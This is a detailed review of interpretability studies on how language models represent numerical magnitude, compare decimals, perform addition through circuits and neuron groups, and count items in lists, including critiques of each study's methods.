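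A linear probe might do part of the comparison itself, though. If a hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, the probe can subtract one from the other and check whether the result is positive. Yuchi and colleagues also predicted the size of each number separately and compared the two predictions. For four of the seven models, the probe trained directly on the comparison did much better than this method, so those models had probably already compared the numbers. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, which is consistent with the information being available, although fine-tuning may also have taught them to compare. Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the hidden states while the models were answering, so it remains unclear why the comparison has so little effect on the answer when a probe can read it so easily.

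## How models represent the size of numbers

Yuchi and colleagues' probes could pick the larger of two numbers even when the models often answered wrongly. This result does not show how a model represents a number's size, or magnitude. Two numbers can differ greatly in magnitude even when their digits are almost the same. For example, "100" and "900" differ by one character, but the second is nine times the first.

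Yuchi and colleagues recount that Eric Wallace and others showed in 2019 that numerical information can be extracted from static word vectors as well as from hidden states. A model therefore does not need to be a transformer to represent roughly which numbers are large. Later studies have mostly examined how a model's hidden states encode size, and how precisely.

### Four accounts and two pairs of numbers

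A model might place numbers on an evenly spaced line, where 1 is as far from 2 as 99 is from 100. It might use a compressed line, where distance depends on ratio, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. It might encode each digit separately, without representing the number's overall size. Or the distance between its representations of two numbers might depend on both their numerical difference and the similarity of their written strings. The table shows what each account implies for two pairs of numbers.

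| Account | 99 and 100 | 9.11 and 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 1 unit apart | 0.79 units apart |
| Compressed line | Almost the same point (ratio 1.01) | About eight times as far apart as 99 and 100 (ratio 1.09) |
| A code for each digit | Every digit changes | Same units digit, different tenths and hundredths |
| String similarity | No shared characters, three edits apart | Both start with "9.", two edits apart |

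Models are known for getting 9.11 and 9.9 the wrong way round, but a model that read its answers off a compressed line would have more trouble with 99 and 100. A model that uses digit codes can easily compare 9.11 and 9.9 if it lines up the decimal places and compares 1 tenth with 9 tenths, but it will go wrong if it treats the digits after the point as the whole numbers 11 and 9. None of the four accounts explains how a model turns stored sizes into an answer, though researchers have traced this process for "greater than" in GPT-2.

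### Evidence for a compressed line

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a number line using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, without using the numbers' values. A probe can detect a faint number line among many other features, but principal component analysis finds one only if it is the main way the hidden states differ.

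They took numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, averaged the positions of each group along this direction, and estimated β, the ratio of each gap between neighbouring groups to the one before. On an evenly spaced line, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line, the gaps are equal and β is 1. In six models β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, much closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. The numbers were also almost in order in five of the models, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but in Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was only 0.41.

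Larger numbers often take more tokens, so such a line might reflect token count instead of magnitude. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random strings of letters that took as many tokens as the numbers. In GPT-2 the letter strings showed almost no order, with a rank correlation of 0.11. But in Pythia-2.8B they had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, against 0.94 and 0.54 for numbers. Token count could produce nearly the whole pattern in Pythia-2.8B, so the evidence for a line ordered by magnitude is much better for some models than for others.

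In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers in addition questions. "Linearly" in the title describes the probes. Because they predicted logarithms, their success does not show that the numbers are evenly spaced, so it does not contradict a compressed number line.

Their probes scored very well at every layer of Llama-2 and Mistral. But the numbers had from 2 to 10 digits, and if they were spread evenly within each length, a program that only counted digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. The change between layers is better evidence that the model computed more than the length. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions formed flat bands, one for each length, and by layer 10 they followed the true values closely. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within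 1% of the right number, which is far too imprecise for exact addition.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences in the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while ordinary differences explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better at all 16 of the later layers tested in both Llama and Mistral. The version of Llama without chat training gave almost the same result, so the logarithmic spacing comes from pretraining.

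Cacioli found that the number of digits explained much less than magnitude did, and concluded that digit structure is secondary. But the number of digits doesn't show which digits a number contains. Nearly all the numbers above 9 in the test were also round, such as 40 or 700, so the test had little chance of detecting a separate code for the units or tens.

### Evidence for separate digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in addition. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. For a sum of 833, it was more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, the kind of near miss expected if it added approximate magnitudes.

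They also asked the model to compare numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit. On any number line, a difference in the units should be much harder to detect than a difference in the hundreds. But the model got 6% of the pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.

Levy and Geva looked for digit codes in the hidden states by training a probe for each place in the number. Each probe turned the hidden state into a point on a circle, with the ten digits spaced 36 degrees apart so that 9 is next to 0. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed each number as a whole on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its tokenizer does not split 375 into digits,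 and the model must have learned them.

They then changed the codes while the model completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle adds or subtracts 5, so changing the tens digit this way should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of the answers were close to it. Replacing the number's token at random would succeed 0.1% of the time. The model therefore uses these codes, but the low rate of exact success suggests that it also stores the number in some other form.

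An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Mistral reads 5678 digit by digit, and by the time it reaches the 7, a probe can read the value 567 from the hidden state. If the model used that value, replacing the state with the corresponding one from 9999 should change all three digits. When the model was adding 5678 and 1234, the replacement changed its answer from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9. The model used the digit in that state, not the running value.

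Approximate magnitude also has some effect on a model's answers. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the hidden states along the direction that their probe associated with larger answers, Mistral gave a larger answer up to 73% of the time. They counted any increase as a success, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model reads precise values from it.

### Numbers as strings of characters

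The string 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number, and the text that models are trained on contains both uses. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with edit distance and with a compressed numerical distance. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The numerical distance amounts to one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger.

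On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. When numbers appeared in the prompt as int(911), which marks a whole number in Python code, the share explained by edit distance fell to 16%. With str(911), which marks text, it rose to 31%. Context therefore changes the relative influence of the two distances, but edit distance still affected the ratings under int, and numerical distance still affected them under str.

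A request to rate "similarity" is vague, so a model has not made a mistake if its ratings reflect shared digits. Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task with a right answer. In it, a chemist needs a concentration of 785 parts per million, and the available test tubes contain 685 and 791. The 791 tube is much closer, but 685 shares more digits with the target. GPT-4o chose wrongly in 0.02% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 37%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 0.4% and 47%. So confusing numbers with strings can cause many errors in a small model but very few in a stronger one.

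Of the four accounts, even spacing has little support, and the other three conflict less than they appear to. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has ample room for both a rough magnitude and a set of digits, and each method tends to detect the kind of representation it was designed to detect. The digits better explain exact arithmetic, since neither probe results nor the models' errors suggest that the magnitudes are precise enough for it.

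### The extra gap between 99 and 100

On a compressed line, 99 and 100 should almost coincide. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the change in the number of digits increases the distance between them. In six models, the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. The distance did not increase in this way around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change.

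Adding a fixed extra distance between numbers on opposite sides of 10 improved the fit to the hidden states at every layer in the main analysis. Doing the same at 100 also improved the fit at every layer, by about 4 to 13 times as much. This larger improvement does not mean that the gap at 100 is that much wider, because the test there used numbers from 70 to 130, which differ so little in magnitude that any effect of the number of digits stands out more. The extra distance also appeared in Llama, which has one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100, so it does not depend on a change in the number of tokens.

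The extra distance probably helps with comparison, because a whole number with more digits is always larger. Most of the models scored the right answer above the wrong one by a wider margin when the numbers had different lengths, even when the ratio between them was the same. Associating more digits with a larger number would be misleading for decimals such as 9.11 and 9.9.

### Distance and ratio effects

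In 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer showed that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close, as with 1 and 2, than when they are far apart, as with 1 and 9. This is called the distance effect. When the difference is the same, people are also quicker with smaller numbers, so they compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. Both findings fit a ratio effect, in which comparison gets easier as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller increases. Psychologists take these effects as signs that people use an approximate, compressed sense of magnitude even when they read exact symbols.

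*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that Raj Shah, Sashank Varma and others found the same effects in language models in 2023, in vectors that the surrounding sentence had not yet influenced. The 2026 paper extended this to hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order and arithmetic. BERT and Qwen2.5-Math both showed strong distance and ratio effects. BERT also showed the size effect in every task, while Qwen2.5-Math showed it only in some.

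A language model runs through the same layers for an easy comparison as for a hard one, so it has no reaction time to measure. Both studies instead used the similarity between two numbers' vectors, assuming that more similar vectors would be harder to tell apart. A distance effect here means that the vector for 8 is more similar to the vector for 9 than to the vector for 2. This is good evidence that the vectors are arranged in an orderly way, but similarity has no direction, so a model cannot use it to determine that 9 is larger than 8. The effect also appears in vectors for numbers the model has not compared.

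Hu and colleagues' results on notation are more directly relevant to magnitude. In both models, the digits "1" to "9" and the words "one" to "nine" occupied different regions, but the numbers were arranged similarly within each. The models seem to represent the relations between numbers in much the same way in both notations, but represent "3" and "three" separately.

Cacioli tested whether the models' answers were more accurate when the ratio between two quantities was larger, using questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% bigger to 89% when it was three times as big. Cacioli estimated that Llama needs a difference of 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably (a Weber fraction of 0.20). People typically need 10% to 25%, but the uncertainty range for Llama's estimate was 4% to 36%. Mistral's answers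 depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio, although its hidden states had the same compressed arrangement.

Both models did no better than chance when comparing durations or lengths, for which their hidden states were also compressed. However, the questions mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently, so they may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. At an early layer in Llama, altering the magnitude direction changed the model's answers about four times as much as altering a random direction. At a later layer, where the number line was clearest, it changed them hardly more than altering a random direction did, so the clearest number line in a model is not necessarily one it uses.

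A ratio effect in a language model suggests that the model represents magnitudes approximately, which is useful for estimating but unreliable for comparing close numbers. The effect isn't a mark of competence, since a pocket calculator compares exact values and shows no ratio effect.

### Why a model may put 9.11 above 9.9

The most common explanation of this error is tokenization. Ni describes a tokenizer that splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 above 9.9, because 11 is larger than 9. This explanation is plausible, and it explains why models have less trouble with whole numbers, but Ni offers no experiment that changes only the tokens.

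Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, gives evidence that tokenization cannot be the whole cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called 9.11 larger than 9.8 when the question came in a chat or question-and-answer format, but answered correctly in a simpler format with the same tokenizer. The model must therefore have been able to order the two decimals, and something about the chat and question-and-answer formats kept it from doing so.

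Sandoval traced the failure to layer 10, where intervening on any eight of the 16 even-numbered attention heads corrected the answer and intervening on seven or fewer did not. This shows where the format affects the comparison in one model, but not what the format changes. The proposed difference in function between even- and odd-numbered heads needs replication in other models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

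Another possible cause is that the model treats 9.11 as a software version or a book section, which would come after 9.9. A chat format might make that reading more likely, which would fit Sandoval's results. Marjieh and colleagues' int and str experiment shows that context can change how a model treats the same digits, but it used only whole numbers. Levy and Geva also left out decimals, so nobody has shown whether the digit codes keep track of tenths and hundredths. The best-supported explanation at present is that the digits after the point can lead the model to compare the numbers wrongly, and the context determines whether it does.

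It is not clear whether the strongest current models still make the error. In August 2026 Ni described it as a failure of leading models and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on many number tasks, including comparisons of decimals. Claude remained accurate with much longer decimals than the other two, but Ni's survey gives no separate result for 9.11 and 9.9. That pair is now so well known that models might have memorised the answer. A better test would use new pairs of the same kind, such as 7.13 and 7.8, in several formats.

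### Comparing numbers in different notations

Models can't use many of the shortcuts available with whole numbers to answer "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The answer is 580, because 5.7 × 10² is 570, but neither the lengths of the strings nor their first digits show this. Yuchi and colleagues report, only in a footnote, that models compare two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, which cannot hold for every kind of pair, given the mistakes that Levy and Geva found. With mixed notation, GPT-4.1 scored 94% and GPT-4.1-mini 92%, while the seven open models, which have 7 to 8 billion weights, scored 50% to 70%.

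The prompts contained one worked example, and its layout strongly affected the weakest models. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer, and it switched positions when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's two numbers. Using up to five examples improved every model's performance, but the small models were still at chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. The two GPT models got 75% to 85% of these close pairs right.

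The hidden states contained much better information. In Mistral-7B, a linear probe for the logarithm of a number had a median error of about 2.3% on the test questions, so it would typically estimate 580 as between 567 and 593. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was about 19%, or between 487 and 690 for the same number. Numbers in papers may be measurements, dates or section numbers, and the model may represent these differently.

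Across the models, decoding the size of each number separately and then comparing the two was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Probes trained directly on the comparison were generally more accurate on close pairs. For longer numbers, the models' own answers tended to get worse while the probes stayed accurate, so the drop in accuracy does not seem to come from a loss of information about size.

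Models may not represent magnitude the same way in ordinary and scientific notation. A probe trained on both notations predicted the logarithms with an R² above 0.998. But a probe trained only on ordinary notation reached 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary notation. If a model stored magnitude in one shared form, a probe fitted to either notation should work for the other. The probe trained on both may have combined two partly separate codes. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% precision to probes fitted closely to particular prompts.

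They also tried to improve the models' answers by improving the hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model only to produce the right answer. Their version added a small penalty whenever a probe near the top of the network could not tell which number was larger:

total penalty = penalty for the answer + 0.02 × penalty for the probe.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 91.6%, and adding the penalty raised it to 94.8%. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this gain of 3.22 percentage points as an improvement over the original models. Accuracy rose from 95.7% to 99.3% for Mistral-7B but fell from 96.4% to 95.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

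The gain suggests that clearer information about the comparison can help a model answer, but the added penalty also gave the model a second training signal on the same task, so the experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

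## Whether the internal procedure is a rule or a set of heuristics

A model whose hidden states contain the sizes of two numbers still has to derive an answer from them. It may apply a rule, a single procedure that covers every input of its kind. Column addition is a rule because the same steps work for 36 + 59 and for two forty-digit numbers. Or the model may rely on a set of heuristics, many partial patterns that each raise the scores of some possible answers. One pattern might favour answers in the nineties when the two numbers are roughly the right size for such a sum, and another might favour answers ending in 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Neither pattern performs addition, but on familiar inputs the patterns together give the right answer the highest score.

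A rule should work about as well on unfamiliar numbers as on common ones, while heuristics should fail on inputs that too few of them cover. Another test is to remove parts of the network. If every calculation passes through the same part, removing it should disrupt all the answers. Removing one heuristic should mainly affect the inputs it covers, and often only slightly, because other heuristics still contribute to the answer. This test is less decisive than trying unfamiliar numbers, since a network may have spare copies of the parts that carry out a rule.

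### How GPT-2 dates the end of a war

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the smallest GPT-2 model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. Their main score was

total probability of endings above 32 − total probability of endings up to 32,

with the starting year varying from sentence to sentence. GPT-2 averaged 81.7 points out of 100. A model that always answered "99" would do even better, so they also checked that the probabilities jumped at the starting year, and they did. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars in the training text last longer.

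To find the parts responsible, Hanna and colleagues replaced the values on individual connections inside the model with values from the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year, while everything else processed 1732. A part that normally makes years after 32 more likely then does the same for years after 1, including wrong ones such as 15, and the score drops. They tried this on all 144 attention heads and all 12 feed-forward steps.

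Seven attention heads in the middle layers carry the starting year, "32", to the end of the sentence. Their output favours "32", so they pass on the year without comparing it with anything. The comparison happens in the last four feed-forward layers. The first mainly provides input to the other three. The next two raise the scores of the years above 32, and the last raises the scores of roughly the first 50 years after 32.

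Interpretability researchers call such a set of cooperating parts a circuit. When only this circuit received information about 1732 and the rest of the model received 1701, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its score. When the inputs were swapped, the score was −36.6, which means the model gave more probability to impossible years than to possible ones.

Hanna and colleagues then examined the neurons in one of the feed-forward steps. A neuron's activation is a single number that scales a fixed set of changes to the answer scores, so no single neuron can produce a cutoff that moves with the starting year. But the ten most important neurons produced a rough cutoff when their effects were added together. In a simplified version, each ending has its own neuron, and the neuron for 15 lowers the score of "15" whenever the war starts in year 15 or later. For a war that began in 1732, the neurons for every ending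 up to 32 switch on and lower the scores of those endings. Together, the neurons in this example compute "greater than" perfectly for two-digit years.

The hidden states entering these steps are arranged in order of year, like a number line, but the comparison may depend on this order less than the arrangement suggests. Removing the directions that contain the order changed the score very little. Erasing everything a linear probe could read about the year from the attention heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7.

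The circuit also works on sentences that aren't about wars. It retained 88.9% of the model's performance on sentences about a price that "ranges from" one amount to another. On rising lists of years it retained 67.8%, or 90.3% once Hanna and colleagues added one feed-forward step and two attention heads. But GPT-2 also used the circuit where it gives the wrong answer. Given an event that "ended in the year" 1732 and "started in the year 17", the model still favoured later years, and it made the same mistake with dates BC. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model used other parts and repeated "32".

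Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and a general ability. The comparison works across nearly the whole range of two-digit years, but the cues that trigger it do not always match the question. RoBERTa's mistakes with "born in" may have a similar cause.

Later models do the original task better. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, chose a valid year 99.6% of the time. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes something closer to a rule in the Qwen family. At each number in a list, the model computes a yes-or-no flag for whether that number is the largest so far, and changing these flags affects the answer. The same step could in principle work for a list of any length, but the analysis covers only lists of three and does not explain how the model gets from the flags to the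 position of the largest number.

### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Researchers have described how similar models do addition in quite different terms. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for each of the four basic operations. A program matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it helps raise the score of the correct answer, 158, along with neurons for other patterns that the question fits.

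Removing neurons mostly had the effects expected if the model uses heuristics. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the questions that pattern covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other questions. Removing neurons for several patterns that fit the same question did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons for patterns that didn't fit it. When the model got a question wrong, the matching neurons were still present but contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

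These results show that the neurons matter, but calling them memorised heuristics doesn't explain how they come to respond when they do. A neuron that responds whenever a result is between 150 and 180 needs information about the result, so some part of the model must already have done an approximate subtraction.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a procedure for the missing step. They found that a number's hidden state in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B combines a position on a straight line with positions on several circles. On the circle with period 10, as on Levy and Geva's digit circles, each increase of 1 is a turn of 36°, so adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. The table shows this for 36 + 59, with full turns of 360° dropped.

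| Period of the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight line can separate 95 from 195. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. The smaller circles help because 94 and 95 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

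To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted a reconstruction of the right number's hidden state. A reconstruction from the line and circles had 86% of the effect of inserting the whole hidden state, compared with 37% for a smooth curve with as many terms. They also found that the sum's line and circles appear at the end of the question, where later layers turn them into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' lines and circles into the sum's, but hypothesize that it may use identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The sum's line and circles also explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'.

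Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, used it to form a hypothesis about which internal features affect which, and then tested hypotheses of this kind on the model itself. They found two parallel paths for 36 + 59:

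- The rough path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at a sum ending in 5.

The model answers "95" because, of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to its rough estimate of 92. This method needs no carrying, but it works only if the estimate is within about 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the closest number would be 85. When the method fails, its answer should therefore be off by exactly ten.

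The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic questions. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature adds last digits rather than recalling one familiar sum. But they present selected successes, and say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

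### One mechanism under several descriptions

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, as Claude's last-digit path does, while the largest circle and the straight line could supply the rough size. A neuron that responds to odd sums fits one of Nikankin and colleagues' patterns and could also be part of the circle with period 2.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model answers by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, even though it also represents months in a circle, which would give the answer directly. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave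 the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never gave a month.

The addition depends largely on 28 neurons in one feed-forward step, about 0.2% of its neurons. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that step lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form one group per circle, and the neurons in each group together indicate the right position on that circle. Without the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model shifted probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

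Damaging this small group of neurons affects addition in general, as it would if the model used a rule, but each neuron responds only to a partial pattern. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in this detail, and they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to steer its answers by moving the sum around them. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, accordingly calls the account compelling but incomplete.

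*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that neurons in three Llama models mostly kept the same roles whether a calculation appeared in symbols, words or computer code, though less consistently for division. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B sharpened existing circles, which suggests that the circles formed during pretraining.

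These accounts do not yet explain carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models compute the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, with some noise. If so, errors should cluster where that quantity is near the rounding threshold. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study detected carries with probes but did not show that the model used them. It also says that no known work has established a conventional algorithm inside a reasoning model.

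### When a model explains its own method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "95", Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features that produced its answer were from the rough path and the last-digit path. The model had learned from text how people explain addition, and had separately learned a way to add.

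*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a genuine self-report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes. Claude's explanation is not accurate, and even an accurate one might only repeat descriptions of such models in the training text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a simple probe on the model's input did as well as the model's reports. How well a model explains carrying is therefore poor evidence of whether it carries when it adds, or of whether it can add.

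People also misreport their methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. A later analysis found few systematic differences between how people explained their actual choices and how they explained choices they had not made. This does not show that people cannot compare faces.

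### Whether heuristics can amount to reasoning

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still object that a model with a bag of heuristics does not reason about quantity. On this view, each heuristic responds to a pattern and none performs addition, so together they are only a more compact form of memorisation.

Contrary to the objection, finding memorised pieces inside a model is not enough to show that it has no rule, because the pieces may combine into one. In the simplified version of GPT-2's circuit, neurons that each handle one ending jointly compute "greater than" for every two-digit year. Column addition also relies on memorised facts, the hundred sums of two single digits, but it counts as a rule because carrying extends them to numbers of any length.

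People also mix methods. Someone adding 36 and 59 may remember that 6 and 9 make 15 and notice that the total must be a little under 100. Ni cites the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene's view that human number sense combines an approximate system with an exact one, so it is unreasonable to dismiss Claude's two paths just because one of them estimates. But a person can fall back on column addition for long numbers, while Claude's two paths would not be enough for 36,214 + 59,381. An estimate accurate to within 500 leaves about a hundred candidates ending in 5, so the model would need further paths for the middle digits.

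Whether a mechanism looks like a rule also depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks share one abstract procedure for addition on a clock face even when their circuits differ in detail. In Llama, it may be true both that one neuron responds to odd sums and that a group of neurons adds angles. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between procedure and parts, so there may be no single correct level for deciding whether a mechanism is a rule.

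Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, propose a more practical standard. They argue that understanding in a language model requires parts that match the structure of the problem, that the model reliably uses on the right occasions, and that control the answer. These parts need not form one central mechanism. The paper cites a study in which twenty searches of GPT-2 found several circuits that overlapped little and could each perform the same task alone. A model can therefore still do the task after one circuit is damaged because it has another, whether or not either circuit follows a rule.

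Their standard separates failures that a single accuracy score would combine. GPT-2's greater-than circuit works well but also activates on some questions about earlier years. Llama sometimes computes the right sum but still gives the wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues could recover the correct sum in 63% of the month questions it got wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October. In those cases, the error came in converting the sum, 30 in this example, into a month.

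A model gets the same inputs right whatever level of description we choose, but evidence about which additions it gets right is limited. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Lindsey and colleagues, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and Feucht and colleagues used numbers up to 100. Nikankin and colleagues went up to about 1,000 in Llama. These numbers are common in text, and each is a single token in the open models studied. A rule and a large set of heuristics could behave almost identically on them. Tests with longer numbers, or with models such as Gemma that read one digit at a time, would distinguish the two better.

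## Counting

An addition question gives a model two numbers, whereas a counting question requires it to work out how many items are in a collection. In the 1970s, the psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel set out the principles that children follow when they count. Each object gets exactly one tag, usually a number word. The tags always come in the same order, and the last one gives the total. The objects can be of any kind and can be counted in any order.

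Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, use a further principle that lets counting continue past familiar numbers. If one number word refers to sets of *n* things, the next refers to sets of *n* + 1. Children learn the first few number words separately and then apply this principle to all the others they know.

A model can get the right answer without counting. Given a list of 12 fruits, it could estimate the length, which would give an answer close to 12, with errors that tend to grow as lists get longer. It could also infer the answer from the number of tokens, which works if every fruit takes one token but fails when "dragon fruit" takes three. Or it could favour a common number, as GPT-4 did when it answered "30" after McCoy and colleagues gave it 29 letters. Experimenters can tell these methods apart by using longer items, adding items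 that should not count, and comparing neighbouring lengths such as 11 and 12.

### What a model can count in one pass

A language model that has to answer immediately processes the whole list in a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the result of the one before, so a model with 32 layers could add one to a running total only about 32 times. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out this limit. To count longer lists in one pass, a model has to combine many items at once using attention, the only step that combines tokens.

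Attention computes a weighted average. Suppose 3 of the 10 words in a list are "apple", and the model gives each "apple" a value of 1 and every other word a value of 0. With equal weights, attention returns 3/10, or 0.3. A list of 20 words, 6 of them "apple", also gives 0.3. The average is the share *k*/*n*, so the model can recover the count *k* only if it also has the length *n*. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a layer without information about position gives the same output for a list and for that list written twice.

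Neighbouring counts also get harder to separate as the list grows. One more apple raises the share by 0.1 in a list of 10 words, but only by 0.01 in a list of 100. If noise in the hidden state shifts the encoded share by 0.02 either way, the model can distinguish 3 apples from 4 in the short list, but not 30 from 31 in the long one.

Yehudai and colleagues describe a counting method that works without knowing the list's length. All the attention goes to copies of the word being counted, so each of the *k* copies gets a weight of 1/*k*. If one copy carries a special mark, the output contains that mark multiplied by 1/*k*, and the feed-forward step can turn 1/*k* back into *k*. But the values of 1/*k* get closer together as *k* grows. They are 0.25 and 0.2 for 4 and 5 copies, and 0.0200 and 0.0196 for 50 and 51, a gap about 130 times smaller. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the number of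 neurons needed for an accurate conversion grows in proportion to the longest list, so a model of fixed size cannot count lists of every length this way.

Another method is to keep a separate tally for each word. This works well if each vocabulary word has its own independent direction in the hidden state, but a hidden state has only as many independent directions as it has numbers. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and represents three words, "apple" as (1, 0), "pear" as (0, 1) and "plum" as (0.6, 0.8). Ten plums add up to (6, 8), and so do six apples and eight pears. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborova (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found that small transformers adopt two similar strategies, which they call relation-based and inventory-based counting.

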